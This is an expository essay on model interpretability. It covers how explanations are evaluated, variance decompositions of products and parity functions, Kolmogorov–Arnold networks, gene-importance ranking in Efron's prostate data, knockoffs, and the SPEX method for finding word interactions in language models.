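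Researchers can measure how much information an explanation contains without testing it on people. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes predictors built from explanations alone, and *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) took a similar approach. In the 2026 study, a black box had an AUC of 0.917, a predictor rebuilt from its Shapley explanations reached 0.895, and an additive model trained directly on the data reached 0.900. The explanations therefore contained nearly as much information about the task as the additive model did, although it was extracted by a computer rather than a person.

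In the apartment experiments, the two-feature weights contained enough information to work out the model's output, and people were able to use them to guess it. In a pilot, people who had seen these weights on earlier apartments even began to make estimates close to the model's predictions before seeing those predictions. The eight-feature weights also contained enough information, but the people who had them were the worst at guessing the model's output.

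To spot the bad price, people also need to know that a third bathroom adds little to a one-bedroom apartment, a fact that neither version of the model contains. Importance and dependence can fully describe how a model reaches its output without showing whether the output is right.

### Are auditors and developers different?

A defender of glass boxes can reply that these are short tasks, mostly done by people with no stake in the model, while the readers who matter are auditors and developers with time to study it. The apartment experiments support this reply. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their traps by looking at the weights, which easily showed them that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that such cases would have been harder to find in a black box. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately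 and were less willing to deploy the model.

Explanations don't always help experienced professionals, though. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, studied 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, over 3,735 case reviews. The analysts saw one of eight kinds of Shapley values or no explanation. None of the eight made their decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the analysts more confident. This only partly answers the complaint about lay users, because the analysts judged individual cases and had no dependence curves.

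Guo and colleagues simulated something closer to an audit, with a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of the human auditor. It had to decide whether another model's training data had included toxic comments, given the internal features that most influenced that model's output. Three features were enough for an ideal reader to do almost as well as possible, and further features added no information. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five, which left it well short of the ideal reader's. Human auditors might do better or worse.

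A direct test would give auditors the same faulty model, let half read its curves and the other half only query its predictions, and count the faults each group found. None of these experiments did that. The best evidence that glass boxes help auditors still comes from cases like the pneumonia model, where the people who found the faults had built the model.

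## A product of a hundred variables: when low-order parts are not enough

People in the apartment experiments already had trouble with eight weights. A model with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ parts, including 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. It can therefore be a usable glass box only if parts of order one, two or three account for nearly all the variance and most of those parts are negligible.

Bastian and Rabitz, who make this assumption, cite a large body of earlier work that supports it. They expect it to hold when the inputs are meaningful in relation to the output, as in physical systems, where both are observable quantities. The six datasets that Ferrere and colleagues tested also support the assumption, but none had more than 81 variables.

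One plausible reason is that physical inputs often vary by only a few percent around a working value, and most smooth functions are close to a straight line over such a narrow range. We can work out how narrow the range has to be from an example in Bastian and Rabitz's paper.

### Where the variance of a product lies

The example is the product f = x₁x₂…xₙ of independent variables with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their coefficient of variation is c = σ/μ, so when c = 1/4, a typical deviation is a quarter of the mean.

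We can write each variable as μ(1 + cz), where z has mean 0 and variance 1. For two variables, the product is then

μ²(1 + cz₁ + cz₂ + c²z₁z₂)

These four terms are the constant, the two main effects and the interaction. With n variables, multiplying out gives one term for every group of variables. The term for a group of k variables is μⁿcᵏ times the product of their z's, so its variance is μ²ⁿc²ᵏ. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from n, the share of the variance at order k is

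C(n, k) c²ᵏ / [(1 + c²)ⁿ − 1]

These shares follow a binomial distribution with the zero outcome removed. Suppose we toss n biased coins, each with probability p = c²/(1 + c²) of landing heads. The probability of k heads is C(n, k)pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which equals C(n, k)c²ᵏ/(1 + c²)ⁿ. The outcome with no heads corresponds to the constant, which has no variance, so we condition on at least one head and get the share above.

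With c = 1/4, p is 1/17, so ten coins average 0.6 heads and a hundred average about 6. For ten variables, main effects therefore account for 75% of the variance and pairs for 21%, a total of 96%. For a hundred variables, main effects and pairs together account for only 6%, and adding triples raises the total to 15%. To reach 90%, an analyst would need all the parts up to order nine, which number about 2.1 trillion.

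With a hundred variables, each main effect accounts for 0.015% of the variance, and each interaction accounts for less. The threshold of 0.01 (1%) that Bastian and Rabitz used for the California housing data would therefore exclude all of them. But each variable has a total importance of about 6%, roughly 400 times that of its main effect, because it takes part in so many interactions.

The number of variables therefore matters as much as their spread. With a hundred variables in the product, c would have to fall to about 0.08 for the first two orders to account for 95% of the variance.

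### Boosted trees on the same product

Bastian and Rabitz also tested whether a larger c makes the product harder to learn. They drew 10,000 cases with ten inputs between 0 and 1, trained 5,000 boosted trees up to six levels deep, and repeated this 50 times for each value of c. They scaled the output to a variance of about 1, so always predicting the average should give an error of about 1.

| c | Variance at orders 1 and 2 | Variance up to order 6 | Mean squared test error |
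|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 96% | 100% | 0.12 |
| 1/2 | 64% | 99.9% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 5% | 83% | 10.1 |

Trees six levels deep can represent interactions of up to six variables, so at c = 1/2 they could represent almost all of the product. The error still tripled, which suggests that high-order parts are hard to learn even when a model can represent them.

The last row is weaker evidence because its error had a standard deviation of 45.6 between runs. At c = 1, the standard deviation of the product is 32 times its mean, because most of the variance comes from rare cases in which nearly all ten inputs are large. If the training data contain few such cases and the test data contain an extreme one, the error can be huge whatever the order of the parts.

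Another easy way to explain the product is that raising any one input by 10% raises the output by 10%, whatever the other inputs are. For positive inputs, the logarithm of the product is the sum of the logarithms, which has only main effects. Whether low-order parts are enough can therefore depend on the scale of the output. The pneumonia model also used a different scale, adding up log odds instead of probabilities.

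### A one-line rule with no low-order parts

Now suppose each variable is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each variable's mean is 0, so c is infinite and every coin lands heads. All the variance of the product is therefore at order n.

If we fix 99 of the 100 variables and average over the remaining one, the output is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the average is zero. The average is also zero if we leave more variables free. The recursion for independent inputs builds every part from such averages, so every part below order 100 is zero. The order-100 part is therefore the function itself, and the decomposition adds no explanation.

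Yet the rule can be stated in one line. The output is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if it is odd. Computers use this rule, known as parity, to detect errors in stored or transmitted data.

All 100 main effects and all 4,950 pair surfaces are flat, so an additive model with pairs can't do better than guessing. Permutation importance shows that each variable matters, but not how it affects the prediction. Shuffling one variable changes its sign in half the cases, which raises the error rate of a perfect model from 0 to 50%.

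Parity has only one nonzero part, which involves all the variables, so a decomposition can have few parts without having low order. Methods for language models, discussed later, rely on there being few interactions. The decomposition of the product with c = 1/4 has neither few parts nor low order.

Parity is a contrived example, but the poker-hand classifier, whose main effects explained almost nothing, is a more natural one. Better inputs can help. If we add the number of −1s as an input, parity becomes a zigzag curve in one variable, but someone has to know which input to add. The short descriptions of parity and of the product both use an intermediate quantity, a count for parity and a sum of logarithms for the product. A function can be simple to state in this way and still have no low-order decomposition in its original variables.

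### Kolmogorov's theorem

Kolmogorov's theorem, which Bastian and Rabitz cite in support of their assumption, also goes through intermediate sums. The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proved it in 1957 for every continuous function of n variables between 0 and 1:

f(x) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q1(x₁) + φ_q2(x₂) + … + φ_qn(xₙ)), with q running from 1 to 2n + 1

Each inner function φ takes one input variable, and each outer function Φ takes one sum. For a hundred variables, there are 20,100 inner functions and 201 outer functions, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ parts. Later mathematicians reduced these to a single inner function, shifted and rescaled, and a single outer function, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025).

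The inner functions don't depend on f, so this isn't the ideal glass box it appears to be. The same inner curves are used for house prices and for pneumonia. The curves for x₁ are the same even if f ignores x₁, so we can't tell from them whether or how x₁ matters.

The inner functions instead give each small region of the input space its own address. Suppose there are two inputs and we keep only the first decimal of each. The point (0.37, 0.52) becomes 3 and 5, and 10 × 3 + 5 gives the address 35. This address is a sum of two one-variable step functions. An outer function can then assign any value to each of the 100 addresses. But address 39 is the region near (0.3, 0.9), and address 40 is near (0.4, 0), almost at the opposite edge. Even if f is smooth, the outer function will usually jump between them. With a hundred inputs, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ addresses in a single row.

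Kolmogorov's construction refines the steps indefinitely and uses shifted copies to cover the gaps between regions. Song, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2-Smoothness* that the resulting inner functions rise continuously but typically have a slope of zero almost everywhere. They add that a result by Anatoli Vitushkin rules out smoothing the functions while keeping the theorem exact. According to *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* (2017), rough functions also take so much memory and computation to store and evaluate that the representation is impractical.

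Song and colleagues build an approximate version with smooth inner and outer functions. For functions with bounded slopes, its error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of outer functions. But its inner functions still don't depend on f, and it still works by giving regions addresses. The weight on the first variable is of order N¹⁻ⁿ, so with N = 10 and n = 100 variables it is about 10⁻⁹⁹. Ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits, would lose that variable in the sum.

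### Networks named after the theorem

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *KAN* that machine learning researchers had come to regard the theorem as "theoretically sound but practically useless". Their Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), also named after Kolmogorov's student Vladimir Arnold, keep the theorem's form but not its guarantee. Each connection applies its own smooth curve, and each node adds up its inputs. The network can have any number of layers, and training fits all the curves to the data, so the inner curves now depend on f.

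This form suits both hard examples. A product of a hundred positive variables needs 101 curves: a hundred logarithms and one exponential. Parity also needs 101: a hundred straight lines that add up to the count, and one zigzag applied to that count.

In a small demonstration, Liu and colleagues recovered the formula exp(sin(πx) + y²) from data:

1. They trained a network with 15 curves, using a penalty that favours few active ones.
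2. They removed four of the five middle nodes, which had become useless. This left three curves that looked like a sine, a parabola and an exponential.
3. They replaced each curve with the formula it resembled.
4. They trained the remaining constants, which gave the right answer.

They also proved that when a function has a smooth representation of this kind, the error falls with the fourth power of the number of pieces in each curve, however many inputs there are. They tested their networks on a function of a hundred variables, exp of the average of sin²(πxᵢ/2), and the networks were far more accurate than ordinary ones of similar size. This function is a product of a hundred independent factors. If the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, each factor has a c of only about 0.0035, so by the formula for products, main effects carry 99.9% of the variance. The test shows that the networks can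 be very precise, but it isn't a case where low-order parts fail.

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, prove that KANs still scale badly with the number of variables, n, when functions lack a convenient structure. To keep the largest error below a certain fixed level for every function whose values and first derivatives are at most 1 in size, a standard KAN needs a number of coefficients that grows at least in proportion to 2ⁿ. They also note that ordinary networks can match KANs' favourable scaling on functions made of simple pieces, so the advantage comes mainly from the structure of the function.

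Their experiments used sums of curves, each applied to a weighted sum of some of the inputs. KANs were much more accurate than ordinary networks at moderate sizes when each curve took one input. This advantage shrank sharply when each curve took several, and the smallest ordinary networks usually did better, but KANs were ahead again with the largest networks in the main test. On handwritten digits with randomly assigned labels, which a network can only memorise, an ordinary network with up to 500,000 parameters learned all the labels, while a KAN learned 19%.

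Reading a formula off a trained network is also less reliable than the demonstration suggests. The standard method matches each curve separately to a list of functions such as sines and exponentials. Over a limited range, several functions may fit a curve about equally well, so retraining from a different random start can produce a different formula. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) instead tries each candidate inside the network, retrains briefly and keeps the one with the lowest overall error. On a set of physics formulas, this reduced the typical test error by up to 99.8% and made the recovered formulas more consistent.

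Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, put KAN layers into a language model with about 10 million parameters and could reconstruct all 884,736 curves exactly. Looking at each curve for one second would take a person ten days without a break. Simple formulas fitted 93% of the most active curves almost perfectly when each curve had two pieces, but only 19% with five pieces and 13% with ten, although the models predicted about equally well. The simplicity therefore came mostly from the curves being coarse. On a standard grammar test where guessing scores 50%, small models with KAN layers and with ordinary ones all scored between 62.4% and 63.1%.

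KANs also take more computation to train than ordinary networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, finds no convincing demonstration of them yet at the scale of large language models. Even in the small model, each curve shows only how one internal quantity affects another. To learn how a particular word changes the prediction, a reader would have to follow its effect through thousands of curves in every layer, and through the rest of the model.

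## Six thousand genes: importance when variables far outnumber patients

The product of a hundred variables was hard to decompose even though we knew its formula exactly. Medical researchers more often don't know the formula and have too few cases to learn it. A microarray, for example, measures the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, but a study may include only about a hundred people.

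Breiman thought random forests were well suited to data with far more variables than cases. Statisticians usually delete variables before fitting a model to such data, but he believed that newer methods "thrive on variables". One of his examples in 2001 was a set of 81 lymphoma samples in three classes, with measurements of 4,682 genes. He ran a forest on all the genes, reported that its error was low without giving a figure, and plotted an importance for each gene. He wrote that the plot was consistent with the results of other algorithmic methods but seemed to have sharper detail, though he did not test whether the ranking of the genes was right.

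Efron, who had asked Breiman in what sense a variable is "important", ran such a test nineteen years later on a similar dataset.

### Removing the most important genes

In *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*, Efron (2020) used measurements of 6,033 genes from 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without. He randomly divided the men into two halves, each with 26 patients and 25 controls, and grew a forest on one half. It misclassified one of the 51 men in the other half, an error rate of 2%. On the same 51 men, boosted trees made two errors, a neural network seven or eight, and a support vector machine eleven. Over 100 random divisions, the forest's average error rate was 3.7%.

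The forest gave a positive Gini importance to 348 genes, the ones that its trees had used in at least one split. Gene 1031 came first, and about 25 others stood out from the rest. Efron then deleted the highest-ranked genes from the data, grew a new forest and counted its errors on the 51 test men:

| Top genes removed | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 348 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
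| Test errors | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The last forest used 364 genes, none of them in the first forest, and made no errors. When Efron deleted those as well, a forest grown on the remaining 5,321 genes made one error.

With only 51 men in the test set, the differences between zero and three errors are probably due to chance, so the table can't rule out a small loss of accuracy. But the top-ranked genes clearly contain little information that the others lack. Hundreds of genes can stand in for hundreds of others, much as one variable could stand in for another in the hepatitis data.

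The ranking also seems to depend on the run. The slides for Efron's talk *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* describe essentially the same analysis, but the top two genes are 1022 and 5569. Solari repeated the analysis in university course slides of the same title and got a forest that used only 129 genes, also with an error of 2%.

### Why prediction is easier than attribution

Efron uses "attribution" to mean identifying which variables matter. He argues that it is much harder than prediction, because a predictor can combine many weak signals, while attribution requires judging each variable separately.

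Suppose a study measures 6,000 independent genes in 50 patients and 50 healthy people. For 200 of the genes, average activity differs between the groups by half a standard deviation. The other 5,800 are useless for telling the groups apart. A classifier using only one of the 200 informative genes would misclassify 40% of new people.

For each gene, we calculate z, the difference between the two group averages divided by its standard error. It varies around 0 for useless genes and around 2.5 (or −2.5) for informative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. We keep the genes whose z is beyond some cutoff in either direction. To classify a new person, we add up their values for those genes, with a minus sign for genes that were less active in patients. On average, this gives:

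| Cutoff for z | Informative genes kept | Useless genes kept | Useless share of the list | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 264 | 66% | 4% |
| 3 | 62 | 16 | 20% | 4% |
| 4 | 13 | 0.4 | 3% | 18% |

The first two predictors are equally accurate, although two thirds of the genes in one list are useless, compared with a fifth in the other. We therefore can't use test error to judge what fraction of the genes in a list are informative. The strictest cutoff gives a list we can trust, but it misses 187 of the 200 informative genes and makes prediction much worse.

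Prediction works because the contributions of the informative genes add up, while the random contributions of the useless genes partly cancel. The noise in the total therefore grows only with the square root of the number of useless genes. But the number of useless genes that make the list at a given cutoff grows in direct proportion to their total number.

Efron derives the corresponding rule for very large numbers of independent genes, assuming that all the informative ones are equally informative. If the number of useless genes quadruples, accurate prediction requires twice as many informative genes, but effective attribution requires four times as many. Real genes are correlated, so the rule is only a rough guide to the prostate data.

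Prediction is also easier than estimating an unknown quantity, so crude methods can predict well. Suppose we have 25 measurements that vary normally around a true average. Their median estimates that average with a squared error 57% larger than their mean does. When we use each to predict the next measurement, the median's squared error is only 2% larger, because most of the error comes from variation in the new measurement, which neither method can reduce.

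### Early and late patients

Efron then divided the men differently, training the forest on the 26 patients and 25 controls with the lowest ID numbers and testing it on the rest. The forest made 12 errors (24%) instead of one, and boosted trees made 14. Solari got similar error rates for forests, 22% and 25%.

Efron suspects that the ID numbers follow the order in which the study collected its subjects, and that its methods changed slightly over time. The evidence is mixed, because one of the main patterns in the controls' data drifted with ID number but the patients' data did not. If he is right, a random split hides the problem, because both halves contain men from every period.

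He also constructed an example in which the cause is known. One person a day joins an imaginary study for 400 days, alternating between treatment and control. Each of 200 genes has, on average, one 30-day episode in which it differs strongly between the groups, in a random direction. A forest had an error of 19% on 80 randomly chosen people but about 45% on the last 80, hardly better than guessing, because a gene that is important for a month can be useless afterwards.

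Efron wrote that he would worry about recommending the prostate forest to a friend concerned about the disease. His worry is also a problem for Breiman's argument that a more accurate model deserves more trust about which variables matter. That argument requires accuracy on new patients, which a random split of the data may not measure.

### What other statisticians replied

The journal published several replies. In *Discussion of “Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution” by Bradley Efron*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020) saw "more of a continuum" between old and new methods. In his rejoinder, Efron (2020) quoted Bin Yu and Rebecca Barter, who objected that the "truth" in traditional regression models "is rarely justified or validated". Efron conceded that the two traditions had more in common than he had said, but still saw a disconnect between them.

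One can also object that the early/late split shows that a test set should resemble the cases on which people will use the model. Researchers can choose such a test set for any method, so the split is no argument against prediction algorithms. Some researchers have also used importance scores from forests successfully, for example to find gene interactions in fruit fly embryos. These successes show that a ranking can be a good source of hypotheses, but not how many of the genes in a given ranking are false leads.

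Xie and Zheng (2020), in *Discussion of Professor Bradley Efron’s Article on “Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution”*, agreed that prediction is the easier task and showed how robust it can be. They used conformal prediction, which turns a model's errors on left-out cases into a range for each new outcome. In a simulation with 300 training cases, they aimed for ranges that would contain 95% of new outcomes.

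| Model | New cases like the training cases | New cases from a different population |
|---|---|---|
| Correct form, carefully fitted | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| Network with 20 layers | 99% | 71% |
| Network with 100 layers | 99% | 69.5% |
| No inputs at all | 98.5% | 68.5% |

The model in the last row ignores every variable, yet its ranges were reliable and only 18% wider than the correct model's when the new cases resembled the training cases. Reliable ranges of this kind are therefore no evidence about which variables matter.

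### Choosing a null hypothesis

To defend a claim that a gene matters, a researcher first has to say what would be true if it didn't. This is the null hypothesis, and it can take two forms:

- **Marginal:** the gene's activity has the same distribution in patients and controls.
- **Conditional:** once we know all the other genes, this one tells us nothing more about who has cancer.

If two genes are exact copies and both are more active in patients, the marginal null hypothesis is false for both, but the conditional one is true for both. The reverse holds for parity, because each input matters only in combination with the others. A biologist who wants to find every gene whose activity changes with cancer should test the marginal hypothesis, while someone designing a cheaper diagnostic test may care more about the conditional one.

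The next problem is the number of tests. If all 6,033 genes were useless, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 300 false positives. A strict remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of genes, which limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless genes among those selected.

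For the prostate data, Efron used a related measure, the local false discovery rate. It compares the number of genes with a z near some value with the number expected there if nearly all genes were useless. At z = 4, he estimated a 13% probability that a gene is useless. For 29 genes the estimate was at most 20%, so we should expect no more than about six of them to be false discoveries.

The lasso made 13 errors on the 51 test men and the forest made one, so Breiman's rule of trusting the more accurate model would have picked the forest. But when Efron applied the lasso to all 102 men, the 29 genes it ranked as most influential also had large z-values. A poor predictor can therefore give useful hints about attribution, and the ranking from an excellent one can have almost no bearing on how well it predicts.

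A list should also be stable, meaning that most of it should survive a different sample of patients or another run of the algorithm. The best check is new data. Efron's paper includes a study of 812 very ill newborn babies, with 11 variables that the researchers had chosen from 81. A logistic regression on another 246 babies from the following year gave similar weights, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the originals. The original model's error rose only from 20% to 22% on the new babies. The stability of these weights can't be compared fairly with that of the forest's importances, because 11 weights are much easier to estimate than 6,033 importances.

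### Knockoffs

The conditional hypothesis is harder to test, because a useless gene can get a high importance through its correlation with a useful one. Knockoffs deal with this by giving every gene an artificial rival that has the same correlations. Emmanuel Candès and colleagues published a version in 2018 that works with almost any model. Candès, in *Sailing Through Data*, outlines the main idea. The full procedure is as follows:

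1. Generate an artificial copy of each gene, its knockoff, without looking at who has cancer. The copies must be such that swapping any set of genes with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the inputs unchanged.
2. Train a model on the genes and the knockoffs together, and calculate an importance for each. For the prostate data, the model would have 12,066 inputs.
3. Subtract each knockoff's importance from that of its original to get a score W.
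4. Choose a target for the false discovery rate, such as 10%. Find the smallest positive threshold t at which the number of genes with W at or below −t, plus one, is at most 10% of the number with W at or above t.
5. Report the genes with W at or above t.

If a gene adds no predictive information beyond the other genes, the model can't distinguish it from its knockoff, so its W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores is therefore a rough estimate of how many large positive scores are due to luck. If 30 genes have a W of 2 or more and two have a W of −2 or less, the estimated share of false discoveries is (2 + 1)/30, or 10%, so we can report the 30 genes.

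A shuffled copy of a gene would not work as a comparison for judging the gene's importance. Shuffling removes the gene's correlations with the other genes, so a useless gene that is correlated with a useful one could easily score higher than its shuffled copy.

The method assumes nothing about how the outcome depends on the inputs, but to generate exact knockoffs we need to know the joint distribution of the inputs. This requirement is reasonable in some genetic studies, where researchers have good models of how people inherit DNA variants and large samples to learn from. The method's developers applied it to data on Crohn's disease in the United Kingdom and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. They also reported that it was robust to errors in the estimated distribution. But we have no such model for gene activity, and even if it followed a normal distribution, we would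 have to estimate about 18 million variances and covariances for 6,033 genes from only 102 men.

Strong correlation also makes real effects harder to detect. Take two normal variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Each variable's knockoff must also have a correlation of 0.9 with the other variable. If we treat the two variables alike, each knockoff must then have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own original. This makes it hard to distinguish the original from its knockoff in a model, even if the original matters. If the two variables are exact duplicates, the knockoffs equal the originals and the method should select neither. Testing correlated genes as a group avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to the group.

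The "plus one" in step 4 also means that, with a target of 10%, the method must report at least ten genes or none. If only five genes matter, it finds nothing, however strong their effects. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) solves this problem by adding a fallback test for each variable that the ordinary method doesn't select. The paper reports more power in every case under the same assumptions, with the largest gains when few variables matter.

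Because knockoffs are random, two runs on the same data can select different genes. Researchers have therefore repeated the procedure many times and combined the results. Another extension tests for associations that hold in several environments, such as different hospitals or periods. This test might have identified the genes in Efron's imaginary study that mattered for only a month.

### A confidence interval for importance

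Knockoffs select variables but don't measure how much each one matters. Brian Williamson and colleagues define the importance of a variable, or group of variables, as how much less accurate the best possible predictor is without it than with all the variables. This is a property of the population rather than of any particular model, so two good algorithms should give similar estimates. To estimate it, an analyst refits a flexible model without the variable, as in the hepatitis example, and reports the difference in test accuracy with its uncertainty.

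Suppose we test both models on 1,000 patients. The model with the variable makes 90 errors and the model without it makes 120. Both are wrong about the same 60 patients, so 30 errors are unique to the first model and 60 to the second. The variable's estimated importance is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.94 points and a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 4.8.

The interval is valid only if both models are close to the best possible ones, which is hard with few cases and thousands of variables. In addition, when a variable has no importance, the best predictors with and without it are identical, and the usual formula for the standard error fails. Williamson and colleagues avoid this second problem by measuring the two accuracies on separate groups of cases, which makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

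Removing the 348 genes in Efron's first forest reduced the test errors from one to zero, so their estimated joint importance would be −2 percentage points. One error is too few for a reliable interval, but the estimate gives no reason to think that a diagnostic test needs these genes. Some of them may still be among the 29 whose activity most clearly differs in men with cancer, and a biologist studying the disease would want to know which ones.

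## A language model with a thousand inputs: explaining one answer at a time

In the prostate data, column 1031 holds the activity of the same gene for every man, so we can ask how much that gene matters and how the output changes with it. Text has no such columns, because the fifth word may be "never" in one film review and "the" in the next. A dependence curve for the fifth word would therefore have no single quantity on its horizontal axis, and the fifth word's average importance over many reviews would describe only a position in the text.

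Researchers who want to explain a language model (a neural network trained on text) usually fix one text and vary which parts of it the model receives. Each word or sentence becomes a yes-or-no variable, which they either keep or mask by replacing it with a meaningless placeholder. A text of n words has 2ⁿ masked versions, and f now assigns a number to each. If the model labels reviews, the number can be its score for "positive". If it writes answers, the number can be how likely it is to produce, from the masked version, the answer it gave to the full text.

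The variables now have fixed meanings, but only for one text, so the explanation doesn't carry over to the next review. Each variable has only two values, kept and masked, so we can learn what happens without "never", but not what happens if the reviewer writes "rarely" instead. When the model writes its answer, we learn that the original answer became less likely, but not what the model would have written in its place. A text full of placeholders is also unlike ordinary prose, so the model's response to it may be unreliable, as it was for the records of pregnant men that shuffling created.

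Masking has one advantage: the analyst can make the inputs independent by tossing a fair coin for each word to decide whether to mask it. The simple decomposition for independent inputs then applies, without the complications that correlation caused for house prices.

### Why single-word scores mislead

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show what scores for single words miss. Here are invented scores for the four ways to mask "never" and "fails", with the other words kept:

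| Text the model sees | Score for "positive" |
|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | 4 |
| Her acting ___ fails to impress | −3 |
| Her acting never ___ to impress | −1 |
| Her acting ___ ___ to impress | 0 |

Let s₁ be +1 if we keep "never" and −1 if we mask it, and let s₂ be the same for "fails". These four scores then follow the formula

f = 1.5s₁ + 0.5s₂ + 2s₁s₂

"Never" and "fails" get positive individual scores of 1.5 and 0.5, but "fails" doesn't always raise the model's score. Keeping it lowers the model's score by 3 when "never" is masked and raises it by 5 when "never" is present. The 0.5 is half the average of these two effects. The interaction between the words accounts for 62% of the variance, and a list of single-word scores leaves it out. Shapley values don't show it either, because they would still be 3 and 1 if the interaction were zero.

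For all six words, the formula has one term for every subset of words, 64 in total:

f = a₀ + Σ aᵢsᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + … + a₁…₆s₁s₂…s₆

Mathematicians call the list of coefficients the Fourier transform of f. The square of a coefficient, divided by the total variance, is the importance of that subset, and the coefficient's sign gives the direction of the effect. Each product of signs is a parity function, like the earlier example with a hundred variables, which had no low-order parts.

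### Finding the important subsets

For six words, an analyst can run the model on all 64 masked versions and calculate every coefficient. A thousand words have about 10³⁰¹ masked versions. There are more than 8 trillion subsets even with a limit of five words each.

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these belong to small subsets. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions in language models and found that the vast majority were close to zero, which is direct evidence for the first assumption. The second is plausible for language, since a phrase like "never fails" involves few words. But neither is guaranteed, and Kang and colleagues warn that their method can fail when many coefficients matter.

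For a text of about a thousand words, the method works as follows:

1. Draw eight random lists of words. There are 256 ways to pick some of these lists. For each way, keep the words that appear in an odd number of the picked lists, mask the rest, and run the model.
2. Convert the 256 outputs into 256 sums of coefficients. The masks are designed so that every coefficient of f falls into exactly one sum.
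3. Choose a test list of words. In all 256 masks, switch the words on the list from kept to masked or from masked to kept, and run the model again. A coefficient changes sign if its subset contains an odd number of words from the test list.
4. Repeat step 3 for 55 test lists. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, its pattern of sign changes shows which subset it belongs to.
5. Do all of this with three different sets of random lists. Whenever a large coefficient turns up in one set, subtract it from the sums in the others, which may leave another coefficient alone in its sum. Continue until nothing new appears.

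Step 4 works only if most large coefficients are alone in their sums. Suppose there are 80 large coefficients, about as many as SPEX found in the longest reviews. If they fall into the 256 sums at random, each has a 73% chance of being alone in its sum in a given set, and a 98% chance of being alone in its sum in at least one of the three sets.

The test lists need careful design. If we number the words of the example from 1 to 6, three lists are enough to identify a single word:

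- **List A:** fails, to, impress
- **List B:** acting, never, impress
- **List C:** Her, never, to

The coefficient for "never" changes sign with lists B and C but not with A, and no other single word gives that pattern. But the coefficients for two pairs, "never" with "fails" and "acting" with "to", both change sign with all three lists, so telling pairs apart requires more lists.

Kang and colleagues take their lists from BCH codes, which engineers developed to correct errors in transmitted data. With these lists, different small subsets give clearly different patterns, so a standard decoding algorithm can recover the right subset even if noise from small coefficients reverses some of the signs. In their setup, success is guaranteed if the number of words in the subset plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. This guarantee covers a pair with up to three wrong signs, or a subset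 of five words with none. Their decoder can sometimes correct more errors than the guarantee covers.

Each set of masks is used once unchanged and once for each of the 55 test lists, so the total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs of the model. That is far fewer than 8 trillion subsets, but the model must process 43 million words to explain one answer about a thousand-word text. For texts of up to 14 words, running the model on every possible mask takes fewer runs.

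### How well the explanations predict the model

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the other two, Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, answered questions about a single paragraph (the DROP dataset) and about several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA). The inputs were words for the first two tasks and sentences for HotpotQA.

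The main measure is faithfulness, the share of the variance in the model's output that an explanation reproduces on new random masks. The last column compares against the better of two methods that score each input separately, LIME and Banzhaf values (a relative of Shapley values).

| Task | Inputs | Coefficients SPEX kept | SPEX | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
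| Reviews | 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DROP | 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX is better in every row, but its lead is smaller for the longest inputs, the ones it was designed for. It also keeps fewer coefficients as reviews get longer, probably because the effects of individual words and phrases become too small for it to detect, not because the model's behaviour gets simpler. For paragraphs of 512 to 1,023 words, SPEX leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, so the result is only a partial glass box.

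The results for the longest reviews also need caution, because standard versions of DistilBERT read at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Unless Kang and colleagues changed this limit, much of those reviews can't have affected the output. The DROP results are therefore better evidence that the method works with close to a thousand inputs.

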